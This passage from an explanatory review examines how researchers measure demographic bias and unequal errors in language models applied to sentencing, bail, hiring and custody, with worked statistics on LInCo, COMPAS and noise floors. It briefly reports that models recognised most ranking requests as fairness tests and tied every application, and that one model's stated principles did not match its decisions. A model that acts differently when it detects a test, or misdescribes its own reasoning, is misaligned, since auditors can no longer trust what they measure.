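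Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ran no significance tests. The lean towards mothers in their results matches Czech practice, at least superficially. Courts gave the mother sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. Those figures don't account for who had looked after the children before the divorce.

In *Judging by Appearances?*, Basu, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used photographs as the cue in a bail experiment. They combined Indian bail cases with mugshots of Black and white men and women from the Illinois prison system, then asked four small models that can read both images and text whether to grant bail. The models did poorly for all four groups, and they were highly confident in about 68% of the cases where they refused bail that the real judge had granted.

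American racial categories are a strange choice for Indian cases. Caste and region would be more natural. *FairI Tales* (2025) found that models were consistently biased against Dalits and other marginalised castes, and against people from regions such as Bihar, while favouring Brahmins. That test did not use court cases, so neither experiment shows whether a defendant's caste would affect a bail recommendation.

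*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports an immigration choice experiment in which models slightly favored female applicants, as people did. Most nationalities had no significant effect. In an interview, however, GPT-3.5's response described choosing an applicant for their gender as discrimination. Courts should therefore not treat a model's stated principles as evidence of how it decides.

The direction of bias can reverse between scenarios in the same test. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared emergency calls that described the suspect as a Black man with calls that did not mention race. Describing the suspect as Black raised the average urgency across eleven models by 0.116 on the study's scale when he was drunk and aggressive outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.220 when he was following the caller home at night. Averaging the two scenarios would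 have hidden most of this bias. Both effects were significant in English, but neither was in Mandarin.

### Measuring the courts instead of the model

If models copy the biases of courts, as Struniawski and colleagues and the JudiFair researchers both suggest, those biases should appear in the courts' own judgments. *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) looks for them in Chinese judgments. Ideally, the researchers would have given the same files to judges from different provinces and compared their sentences. Since that was impractical, they trained "virtual judges", small prediction programs that each learn from the judgments of one group.

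The researchers first divide real cases into groups, such as one for each of seven provinces, and train a separate program on each group to predict the sentence from the facts. All the programs then predict sentences for the same set of test cases. If the provinces sentence alike, the predictions should be close.

To compare different crimes, the researchers convert each prediction f to a standard scale, using the average μ and standard deviation σ of the real sentences in the test group:

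F = (f − μ) / σ

The disagreement on one case is the standard deviation of the K converted predictions:

S = √[(1/K) × Σ (Fᵢ − average F)²]

The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, or LInCo, is the average of S over all test cases. For example, if two virtual judges predict 8 and 12 months for a case, and the real sentences average 10 months with a standard deviation of 8, the converted predictions are −0.25 and 0.25, and S for that case is 0.25.

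Wang and colleagues applied the method to criminal cases from a collection of 2.6 million. The table shows five of the nine crimes. For the middle column, they randomly divided cases from a single province into seven groups.

| Crime | Seven provinces | Seven random groups, one province | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
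| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The random groups should agree, but their scores are well above zero because programs trained on different cases make different errors. The score stayed above zero even in artificial data where every group had identical sentences. A theft score of 0.376 between provinces is therefore much weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, though the gap for traffic offences is convincing.

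The researchers conclude that men and women receive much more consistent treatment than people in different provinces. But they compared two groups for gender and seven for province, and the standard deviation of two numbers tends to be smaller than that of seven. If the programs' predictions varied randomly around a common value, the two-group score would average about 64% of the seven-group score. Dividing the gender score for theft by 0.64 gives 0.34, close to the provincial score of 0.376. For drug trafficking, the same adjustment gives 0.28, still far below the provincial score of 0.487. After adjustment, gender inconsistency is still lower for all nine crimes, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

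LInCo also does not show the direction of a difference, so it measures inconsistency and not bias. A score of 0.220 would be the same whether women received shorter or longer sentences.

LInCo uses programs to study judges. The programs learn almost entirely from court judgments, and researchers vary those judgments while keeping the test cases the same. Researchers who test a language model instead keep the model the same and vary the case. LInCo can therefore suggest that thieves in two provinces receive different sentences, but it cannot show whether Llama or GPT-5 treats them differently. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) also uses machine learning to study human immigration judges' decisions, so its results are not evidence about language models either.

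### A stated group, a name or a dialect

Real files seldom state that a defendant belongs to a minority, but nearly all contain a name and many quote the defendant's own words. These cues are more realistic than a stated attribute but harder to interpret. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), a name can mix ancestry or class with broader cultural cues. A dialect changes the wording of the text itself.

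In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how dialect affects language models' decisions in imaginary criminal trials. The only evidence in each trial was a text by the defendant, written in either standard American English or African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy". The prompt never mentioned race.

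The researchers counted the outcome that a model gave the higher probability as its decision. The conviction rate was 68.7% for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the sentence was either life imprisonment or death, the death sentence rate was 27.7% for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

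These differences are large, but the trials were nothing like real ones. Happiness at waking from a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a competent judge would acquit every defendant. The result shows that the models associated the dialect with guilt and severe punishment, but not how much that association would matter in a file containing forensic reports and statements from witnesses and the defendant. The models tested, which range from GPT-2 to GPT-4, are also old.

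Hofmann and colleagues also found that the newer models described African Americans in only positive terms when a prompt named the group. They concluded that training with human feedback had hidden a prejudice that still appeared when prompts used African American English.

Later tests support the finding about dialect but not the contrast with stated race. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions worse on nearly every trait. The researchers measured the gap with Cohen's d, the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It was about 0.6 to 0.7 for articulateness, a moderate effect, and below 0.2 for determination.

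When a model saw both tweets together, the gaps mostly grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialect in these side-by-side prompts widened them further for two of the three models. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that every model it tested associated unfavourable traits with African Americans even when the prompt stated the race, so stating race does not reliably produce less bias than using dialect.

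Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of tweets, not verdicts on people, and a low mark for articulateness may partly be a judgment of style. But the prejudice also appears with other dialects and other kinds of question. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found dialect bias in housing decisions that extended to Nigerian varieties of English and followed both racial identity and the prestige of the variety.

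Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In one legal question, a worker in New Hampshire who gets no overtime pay asks whether the employer is breaking the law. The correct answer does not depend on the worker's race or gender, so any difference between groups is a bias.

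The researchers conveyed the same identity in four ways and separately asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed correctly that the user was Black.

| Cue | Example | Guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attribute | A note that the user is a Black male | 99.3% |
| Name | A note that the user's name is Tyrone | 8.6% to 35.6%, depending on the list of names |
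| Dialect | "I done had" in place of "I have had" | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation | Past chats by a Black user | Under 2% |

Each of the nine comparisons covered one model and one type of advice. In eight of them, at least one cue showed an advantage for Black users while another showed an advantage for white users, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, a researcher could have reported bias for or against Black users, depending on which cue they chose.

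A test with only one cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as misstating the direction, which is slightly too strong because the majority can be wrong. Dialect differed from the majority most often, and it may be the cue a court is most likely to encounter in a transcript.

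Dialect may also affect a model's answers without the model inferring race from it. OLMo never predicted that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It may have responded to the grammar or the simpler sentences. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against non-standard English explained their own results and rejected that explanation, so the cause may differ between models. The litigant gets a different answer whatever the cause, but the cause matters to a court looking for a remedy, because deleting every mention of race from a file would leave the defendant's dialect in it.

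### How the question is asked

Test format is another source of disagreement. An earlier experiment on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated applications one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked applications side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting data, which kept them from picking the most striking comparison afterwards.

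Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40,726 requests to assess applications that differed only in the applicant's name. For each request, the model had to rate an application from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four applicants. Combining three fields, four group comparisons and these three formats gave 36 planned contrasts. The researchers corrected all 36 together for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

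None of the 36 contrasts remained statistically significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants. The shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect of the names on the same measure. The difference between these effects was not significant, so the safe conclusion is that they were of similar size.

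Rankings of applications that differed in only one detail revealed nothing about bias. The models tied four applications every time when only the names differed, but they also did so when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, they said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore had to make the name differences less obvious by using applications of varying quality before they could learn anything from a ranking.

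One of their own checks almost produced a false finding. Rewording the instructions seemed to move Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants', but the researchers then noticed that the two groups had received different applications. With matched applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. Comparing the sentences a model gives to men and women in real, unpaired court files carries a larger risk of the same error.

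A medical experiment found a similar null result using both names and stated race. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel remained significant after correction. But the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. As in the Polish theft case, the choice of system mattered far more than the person's group.

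The most obvious lesson is that legal tests should use the same format in which the court will use the model. Rankings matter less in most trials, where a judge decides one case at a time, but in a custody dispute the judge compares two people directly. Position effects are clearly relevant to courts, given Suttle and Lillis's findings on the order of the two sides' arguments.

The null results do not show that language models are unbiased in court. Vohra and Ravikiran tested short applications rather than court cases, and names were the only cue to group membership. GPT-5.2 usually failed to infer a user's race from a name, so a newer model may also have treated the groups alike partly because it did not detect which group a name belonged to. A defendant's dialect, or an explicit statement of ethnicity in a police report, could still affect a model's output.

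Vohra and Ravikiran's findings conflict less with JudiFair's than the headline results suggest. JudiFair counts biased factors using a looser threshold, and most of GLM-4's effects would not remain significant after a strict correction either. Vohra and Ravikiran's test, at its least sensitive, could detect only effects of 0.22 standard deviations or more. If sentences for an offence had a standard deviation of ten months, a legal test with that sensitivity could miss a bias of two months, which is more than the gap GLM-4 showed between men and women on a five-year sentence.

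## Larger errors for one group than for another

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with one another, but detecting larger errors for one group than for another requires comparing them with an outside reference. The best-known argument about unequal errors predates the use of language models in courts. It concerned COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend.

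### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with records of who had reoffended within two years (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). The main data file covers 7,214 defendants, according to *Predicting Crime*, an online lesson that reuses it.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk, which is the false positive rate for each group. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk, which is the false negative rate. COMPAS therefore tended to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants.

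Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the program was unbiased because its predictions were right about equally often for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that this was how the program looked to Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants "wrongly classified as future criminals".

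The two sides were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to give them a high score anyway.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the data, which inflated the share of defendants who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The 63% and 59% in Northpointe's defence are less reliable, because the mistake changed how often defendants with a high rating were recorded as reoffending.

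### Why the two standards conflict

A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend equally often whichever group they belong to. Northpointe argued, roughly, that COMPAS met this standard, while ProPublica objected that its error rates differed between the groups. Both could be right because the groups had different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). ProPublica's figures imply recorded base rates of about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

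An invented example with 100 people in each group shows the conflict.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

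Each rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is about four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in group B.

Equalising the error rates creates the opposite problem. Suppose a new program has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. It rates 40 people in group A as high risk, and 30 of them (75%) reoffend. In group B it rates 32 people as high risk, and 18 of them (56%) reoffend. A judge who treated a high-risk rating the same way in both groups would be too hard on people in group B.

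Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no adjustment of the program can remove this conflict when base rates differ. The proof follows from the definitions. If p is a group's base rate and v is the share of high-risk ratings that prove right, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value (the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend) and the same false negative rate for two groups, but the groups reoffend at different rates, then its false positive rates must differ. Chouldechova also showed how this can harm the group with the higher rate of reoffending. If a high rating leads to harsher treatment, a larger share of that group's members who would not reoffend are treated harshly.

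Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If scores are calibrated, 100 people with a score of 0.3 will include about 30 who reoffend, so adding up all the scores in a group gives the expected number of its members who reoffend. Now suppose the scores are also balanced. Those who reoffend have an average score of x in both groups, and those who do not have an average score of y in both groups. For a group with base rate p, calibration then requires:

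p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

This rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. In that case, the original equation can hold for both groups only if prediction is perfect, with x = 1 and y = 0.

The proofs do not establish which standard a court should prefer, nor do they justify every gap in errors. In a counterfactual pair, both versions describe the same crime, so the groups have the same mix of cases by construction. If a model's errors differ between the two versions, different base rates cannot explain the difference.

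### Measuring errors in months

A prediction about reoffending is either right or wrong, but a suggested prison term can be wrong by any number of months. Researchers usually measure such errors in two ways. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the prediction and the real sentence, ignoring its direction. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each distance by the real sentence before averaging:

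MAE = (1/n) × Σ |predicted − real|

MAPE = (100%/n) × Σ |predicted − real| / real

Which group has the larger errors can depend on whether they are measured in months or as a percentage of the actual sentence. Suppose that in a set of real cases, men were sentenced to 100 months and a model predicts 120. The error is 20 months, or 20%. If women, who had committed less serious crimes, were sentenced to 20 months and the model predicts 30, the error is 10 months, or 50%. The model's error is larger for men in months but larger for women as a percentage.

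MAPE also gives great weight to short sentences, just as the averages used by Xie and colleagues gave great weight to small awards. If a court imposed two months and a model suggests 24, the error is 1,100%. That case alone would give the model an average error of 110% over ten cases, even if it got the other nine exactly right.

Two examples, the first from Hu and colleagues, show that bias and imbalanced inaccuracy can occur separately. In both, every defendant's real sentence is 150 months.

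| | Predictions for men | Predictions for women | Difference in averages | MAE, men | MAE, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias with equal errors | 100, 100 | 200, 200 | 100 months | 50 months | 50 months |
| Unequal errors with the same average | 150, 150 | 100, 200 | 0 | 0 | 50 months |

In the first example, the errors are equal in size, but the men would leave prison 50 months early and the women 50 months late. A court that checked only the size of the errors would call this model fair.

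In the second example, the averages in months are equal, but the regression that Hu and colleagues use to detect bias would show the women's sentences as about 6% shorter. The regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, and on a logarithmic scale the increase from 150 to 200 months is smaller than the fall from 150 to 100.

### How inaccurate the models were

JudiFair's altered cases come from real judgments, so Hu and colleagues could also compare the models' answers with the courts' decisions. At temperature 0, the mean absolute error averaged about 65 months across the 15 models, and the mean absolute percentage error averaged 219%. An error of 65 months on a 30-month sentence, for example, is 217%.

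DeepSeek R1 32B had the smallest average error, 46 months, and LFM 40B had the largest, 111 months and 555%. Without LFM 40B, the average errors fall to about 62 months and 194% across 14 models, which is still far too inaccurate for a court to rely on.

Many of these errors must have been predicted sentences that were too long. A prediction of zero months is only 100% too short, so a model that never exceeded the real sentence could not have an average error above 100%. The figures don't establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the models are in general several times harsher than the courts, because a minority of cases with short real sentences could account for much of the 219%.

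The prompt may also have made the models look harsher than they would be in use. It included a sample answer, to illustrate the required format, that gave 180 months for intentional homicide. That is the maximum fixed term for a single crime in China, and a number in a prompt can pull a model's answers towards it.

A second possible cause is the instruction to treat unmentioned sentencing factors as non-existent. Suppose a judge took six months off for a confession, but the case description given to the model left the confession out. A model that followed its instructions would then suggest a longer sentence than the judge's and score worse for it. Hu and colleagues do not test either explanation. They could do so by changing the sample answer to 12 months, or by checking whether errors are larger in cases where the judge mentioned a mitigating factor.

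### Which models had unequal errors

To detect imbalanced inaccuracy, Hu and colleagues reused their bias regression but replaced the sentence with the absolute error in months. The coefficient for female defendants, for example, then shows how much larger or smaller the error is when the file describes the defendant as a woman instead of a man.

They report that 14 of the 15 models had more significant differences than chance would explain. The exception was DeepSeek R1 32B, which had nine, about as many as expected by chance. LFM 40B, with 15, is borderline. The probability of it reaching that total by chance is 5.4% if the significance threshold for each test is 0.1 and 10.8% if it is 0.05, both above the usual 5% cutoff. The other 13 models had between 16 and 35. As with bias, the calculation treats the tests as independent, which makes these totals look somewhat more certain than they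 are.

The detailed results for Mistral Small 3 appear to contain a mistake. Its effects, which should be in months, all lie between −0.07 and 0.124, whereas those of the other models are mostly between 1 and 10 months in size. Its figures match the logarithmic coefficients and p-values in its list of biases, so somebody probably copied the wrong list. If the figures were in months, the largest difference in this model's errors would be only about four days. The summary may still be correct, because it lists 18 factors with unequal errors for this model, while the copied list contains 19.

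### When both measures record the same thing

An altered case has no real sentence of its own. If a court sentenced a man to 150 months, nobody knows what it would have given a woman for the same crime. Hu and colleagues do not say which sentence they used for the altered versions. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the team's testing toolkit, defines the error as the distance between the predicted and the "true" sentence, and describes the altered versions as paired with the original case. Neither paper mentions a separate true sentence for an altered version, and the invented example with 150 months uses the same real sentence for men and women. The team therefore almost certainly compared the prediction for every version with the original sentence.

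The researchers do not discuss one consequence of this choice. When both predictions are above the real sentence, the errors differ by the same amount as the predictions. Suppose the court gave 150 months, and a model suggests 200 for the male version and 210 for the female version. Subtracting 150 from each gives errors of 50 and 60 months, which differ by ten months, as the predictions do.

If both predictions are too short, the difference in errors has the opposite sign from the difference in predictions. For a real sentence of 150 months, predictions of 100 and 110 months have errors of 50 and 40 months. Comparing errors adds information beyond comparing predictions only when the predictions fall on opposite sides of the real sentence. For example, predictions of 145 and 155 months are ten months apart but have equal errors.

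The models' errors suggest that they often gave sentences that were too long, so the two measures should largely agree, and the detailed results show that they do. The table compares some of the significant effects, with the logarithmic coefficients converted to percentages.

| Model | Changed fact (and reference) | Effect on the sentence | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Defendant female (male) | 11% longer | 10.0 months larger |
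| Qwen2.5 7B | Defendant from an ethnic minority (Han) | 10% shorter | 10.3 months smaller |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Defendant female (male) | 11% longer | 7.4 months larger |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Defendant female (male) | 4% shorter | 3.3 months smaller |
| GLM-4 | High court (primary court) | 7% longer | 3.9 months larger |
| LFM 7B | Judge has no savings (a million yuan) | 40% shorter | 17.7 months smaller |

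Whenever a changed fact made the sentence longer or shorter, the error grew or shrank with it. The same is true of GLM-4 more generally. More than 20 of its 25 significant effects on the error are also significant effects on the sentence, in the same direction.

Qwen2.5 7B's prison sentences have smaller errors for minority defendants than for Han defendants. The model gives nearly everyone too much prison time, but it gives minority defendants slightly less, which brings their sentences closer to the real ones. The smaller errors therefore do not mean that the model analyzes their cases better.

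On average, each model had 26 biased factors and 22 with unequal errors, but the two counts include many of the same faults. Hu and colleagues also report that models with more biases tend to have more unequal errors (p = 0.018). They present this as a finding about the models, but much of the association probably follows from how the two counts are calculated.

More seriously, the measure can miss the fault it is meant to detect. In the earlier example, the model suggests 150 months for both men, but 100 and 200 for the two women. If the real sentence were 50 months instead of 150, the errors would be 100 months for each man, and 50 and 150 for the women. The average error would be 100 months for both sexes, so the regression would show no imbalance, although the model's suggestions for women are just as erratic as before.

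Researchers could reduce both problems with data they already have. They could correct for each model's general harshness before comparing errors, for instance by multiplying all its sentences by a constant so that their average matches the courts'. They could also report sentences that are too long and too short separately, because the two affect defendants and victims differently.

### Are more accurate models more biased?

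Hu and colleagues found that the models with smaller errors had more biased factors (p = 0.004 for mean absolute error). They suggest that a model becomes more accurate by learning patterns from real judgments, and that it also learns the courts' biases in the process. If so, courts would have to choose between a more accurate model and a fairer one.

The evidence for this depends heavily on one model, LFM 40B, which had both the largest errors and the fewest biased factors. With all 15 models, the correlation between MAE and the number of biased factors is −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about 14% of the time among 14 unrelated pairs of numbers. The correlation with MAPE weakens similarly, from −0.67 to −0.33.

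The explanation that models became more accurate by copying the courts' biases is also doubtful. The results for gender and ethnicity showed that the models' biases often ran in the opposite direction from those that other researchers have found in courts.

### Comparing real groups

Researchers can also test a model on real, unaltered cases brought by men and by women, and compare how often its answers match the actual outcomes for each group. *HALF* (2025) did this with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which a person complains that a state has violated their rights. The models had to predict the relevant articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

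The researchers scored each group with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100, accounts for both missed articles and false alarms, and counts rare articles as much as common ones. GPT-4.1 had the best overall results, averaging 67.3 with cases grouped by the applicant's gender, 63.4 by age and 60.2 by the state being sued. Claude 4 was slightly ahead on gender and close behind on age and state.

The disparity between men and women was at most 2.4 points for any model. The disparity between states was much larger, from 5.6 to 10.6 points. Equal errors can simply mean that a model is equally inaccurate for both groups. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, had no gender disparity but was less accurate overall than the best models.

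Double counting, which affects JudiFair, cannot explain these disparities, because each case has its own outcome. But the groups bring different cases. If most complaints against one state concern prison conditions, and those against another raise unusual questions about property, the second set may be harder for any model or lawyer to predict. The gap between states may therefore reflect the difficulty of the cases more than any unfairness towards a country's residents. Whatever the cause, the gap would still matter to a court that used the model, because people from some countries would receive worse advice than others.

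The researchers also left out invalid predictions. The models often named articles outside the permitted list, and removing these answers kept formatting errors from distorting the comparison. But an invalid answer is useless to a judge, so if the models gave more of them for some states than for others, the published gaps would understate the true ones.

### Are past sentences a fair reference?

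All these measures treat a court's decision as the right answer. Suppose two men commit the same burglary, and judges who distrust outsiders give 24 months to the one born in the city and 30 months to the one born elsewhere. One model suggests 24 months for both, and another suggests the same sentences as the judges. The measures would record a six-month error by the first model for the man born elsewhere, and no error by the second, which repeats the judges' bias.

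| | Born in the city | Born elsewhere | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' sentences | 24 months | 30 months | – |
| Model that treats both alike | 24 months | 24 months | 0 and 6 months |
| Model that copies the judges | 24 months | 30 months | 0 and 0 months |

The fair model appears less accurate for outsiders while the unfair model appears perfect, so a court that used these figures to choose its software would buy the unfair model. This is a practical risk, since Hou and Truex found that minority defendants received longer sentences.

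JudiFair has other problems, but its design largely avoids this one because it compares both versions of a file with the same real sentence. A model that gives the same answer to both versions can therefore never appear imbalanced, however biased the courts were. If the original defendant was the man born elsewhere, the reference is 30 months for both versions. The model that treats both men alike is then wrong by six months each time. The model that copies the judges is wrong by six months for the man born in the city and exactly right for the other, so the test flags it.

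But biased sentences still affect how to interpret the size of the errors. If courts were generally too harsh on a group, a model that gave its members shorter, fairer sentences would have a larger MAE. The average error of 65 months therefore measures disagreement with Chinese judges, not how unfair the predicted sentences are. A disagreement of more than five years is so large, though, that bias in the courts is unlikely to explain much of it.

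The COMPAS data had a related problem, because they show whether the authorities recorded a new offence, not whether the person committed one. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, they will record a larger share of the offences committed there. Better records could show more accurately who reoffended, because that is a fact, but they would not reveal the correct length of a sentence, which is a judgment.

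Courts could also use sentencing guidelines as a reference. These often give a range for an offence, and a test could count how often a model goes outside it for each group. This works well for common crimes, but the ranges tend to be wide, and a model could favour one group while staying inside them. Alternatively, a panel of judges could sentence the same files without knowing the defendants' sex or ethnicity, and researchers could use their average sentence as the reference. That would remove some kinds of bias, but not those that enter earlier, such as when the police decide whom to investigate.

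A more modest approach measures only whether using the model would change the existing differences between groups. For each real case, the researcher subtracts the judge's sentence from the model's and keeps the sign. If the model is on average three months harsher than the judges towards men and nine months harsher towards women, using it would lengthen women's sentences by an average of six months more than men's. The researcher does not have to decide whether the judges were fair, but the calculation also cannot show whether the six-month change would create a new inequality or correct an existing one.

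## How randomness distorts measurements of bias

Hu and colleagues designed their measures of bias and imbalanced inaccuracy to find patterns that hold across many cases. Their third measure, the change rate, is simply how often a model's answer differs between versions of a case. But a model can also answer differently when given the same text twice, so a high change rate does not prove that the changed facts mattered.

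### What the change rate counts

For each extra-legal factor, the researchers find the share of cases in which changing that factor changes the model's output. They then average these shares, giving more weight to factors with more usable cases:

change rate = Σ (wₗ × pₗ) / Σ wₗ

Here pₗ is the share of usable cases in which factor l changes the output, and wₗ is the number of usable cases for that factor. If one factor changes the output in 10% of 1,000 cases and another in 30% of 500, their combined change rate is (100 + 150) / 1,500, or 16.7%.

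Every change in a sentence counts equally toward the change rate, whether it is from 60 to 61 months or from 60 to 120. The direction doesn't matter either, so a model that lengthens every woman's sentence could have the same change rate as one that lengthens half and shortens the rest.

At temperature 0, the change rate ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 58.8% for LFM 40B. At temperature 1, it ranged from 27.8% to 83.7%. The average across the 15 models at temperature 0 is 21%, although the paper gives "over 15%" in one sentence and around 18% in the next. Excluding LFM 40B lowers the average to 18%, and also excluding DeepSeek R1 32B lowers it to 15%, so the lower figures may come from earlier drafts that covered fewer models.

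### The missing noise floor

GLM-4's answer changed in about 14% of cases when one fact changed. To interpret that figure, a court would need to know how often the answer changes when the text stays the same (the noise floor). Hu and colleagues did not measure this on the full test set. They describe repeated runs only in a trial of the prompt, which totalled 420 queries and included three runs of each, and they don't report how often the answers varied.

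Noise accounts for much of the change rate at temperature 1. Nova Lite's rate rose from 19% at temperature 0 to 84% at temperature 1 on the same cases with the same altered facts. Noise is presumably lower at temperature 0 but may not be zero, since commercial servers can return different answers even at that setting.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise floor in medical decisions by giving AI systems 16 invented patients and repeating each case up to ten times without changing anything. Their main model made different decisions in 8.7% of all pairs of runs. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for flagging caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models at default settings, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted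 it.

An obvious remedy is to subtract the noise floor from the change rate and treat the remainder as the effect of the changed fact. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is misleading. For a yes-or-no decision, where δ is the difference between the two versions in the probability of "yes", the expected change rate is:

change rate = average noise floor of the two versions + δ²

Because the effect of the changed fact is squared, a small effect barely raises the change rate. If the fact raises the probability of a prison sentence by 10 percentage points, it adds only one point to the change rate.

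The same thing happens with sentences in months, as an invented example shows.

| Suggested term | Probability, version A | Probability, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 30% | 20% |
| 24 months | 60% | 60% |
| 30 months | 10% | 20% |
| Average term | 22.8 months | 24.0 months |
| Noise floor | 54% | 56% |

The defendant in version B gets 1.2 months more on average, a bias of about 5%. Two runs of version A differ 54% of the time and two runs of version B differ 56% of the time, which makes the average noise floor 55%. A run of version A and a run of version B differ 56% of the time, so the bias raises the change rate only one point above that floor. A researcher who measured the noise floor only on version B would find no increase.

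A change rate is therefore also an upper limit on the noise floor. GLM-4 Flash's average noise floor at temperature 0 should be no higher than about 7.5%, so the model was fairly stable. LFM 40B's noise floor could be anywhere from zero to about 59%.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. If the changed fact has no effect, the changes should be as likely to lengthen a sentence as to shorten it. JudiFair's regression uses the direction, so noise makes its estimates less precise but does not by itself push them towards harsher or more lenient sentences for a group.

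### How noise hides a bias

Suppose a changed fact lengthens sentences by about 2%, or 0.02 on the logarithmic scale, and a researcher tests it with 1,100 pairs of cases. The difference within each pair varies around 0.02, partly because of noise. How clearly the effect stands out depends on the standard deviation of those differences:

t = average effect / (standard deviation / √number of pairs)

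With a standard deviation of 0.2, t is 0.02 / (0.2 / √1,100), or about 3.3. With a standard deviation of 0.6, t is about 1.1. Both models have the same bias, but only the first result is significant at JudiFair's threshold of p < 0.1, which requires a t of about 1.65.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect. Here it is about 95% for the steadier model and 30% for the noisier one. If each model had 20 biases of this size, the researcher would expect to find 19 in the steadier model and six in the noisier one, and might conclude that the noisier model was fairer. Testing the noisier model with the same power would take nine times as many pairs.

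Noise also exaggerates the biases that a test does detect. For the noisier model, an estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.03. A true effect of 0.02 will therefore be significant only when chance inflates the estimate by half or more.

JudiFair's detailed results fit this pattern. The smallest significant effect listed is 1% for GLM-4, which has a change rate of 14%, and about 2.8% for DeepSeek R1 32B, which has a change rate of 55%. More than a dozen of GLM-4's listed effects are smaller than R1's smallest, and R1 could have similar biases that the test could not detect.

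### What happened when the temperature rose

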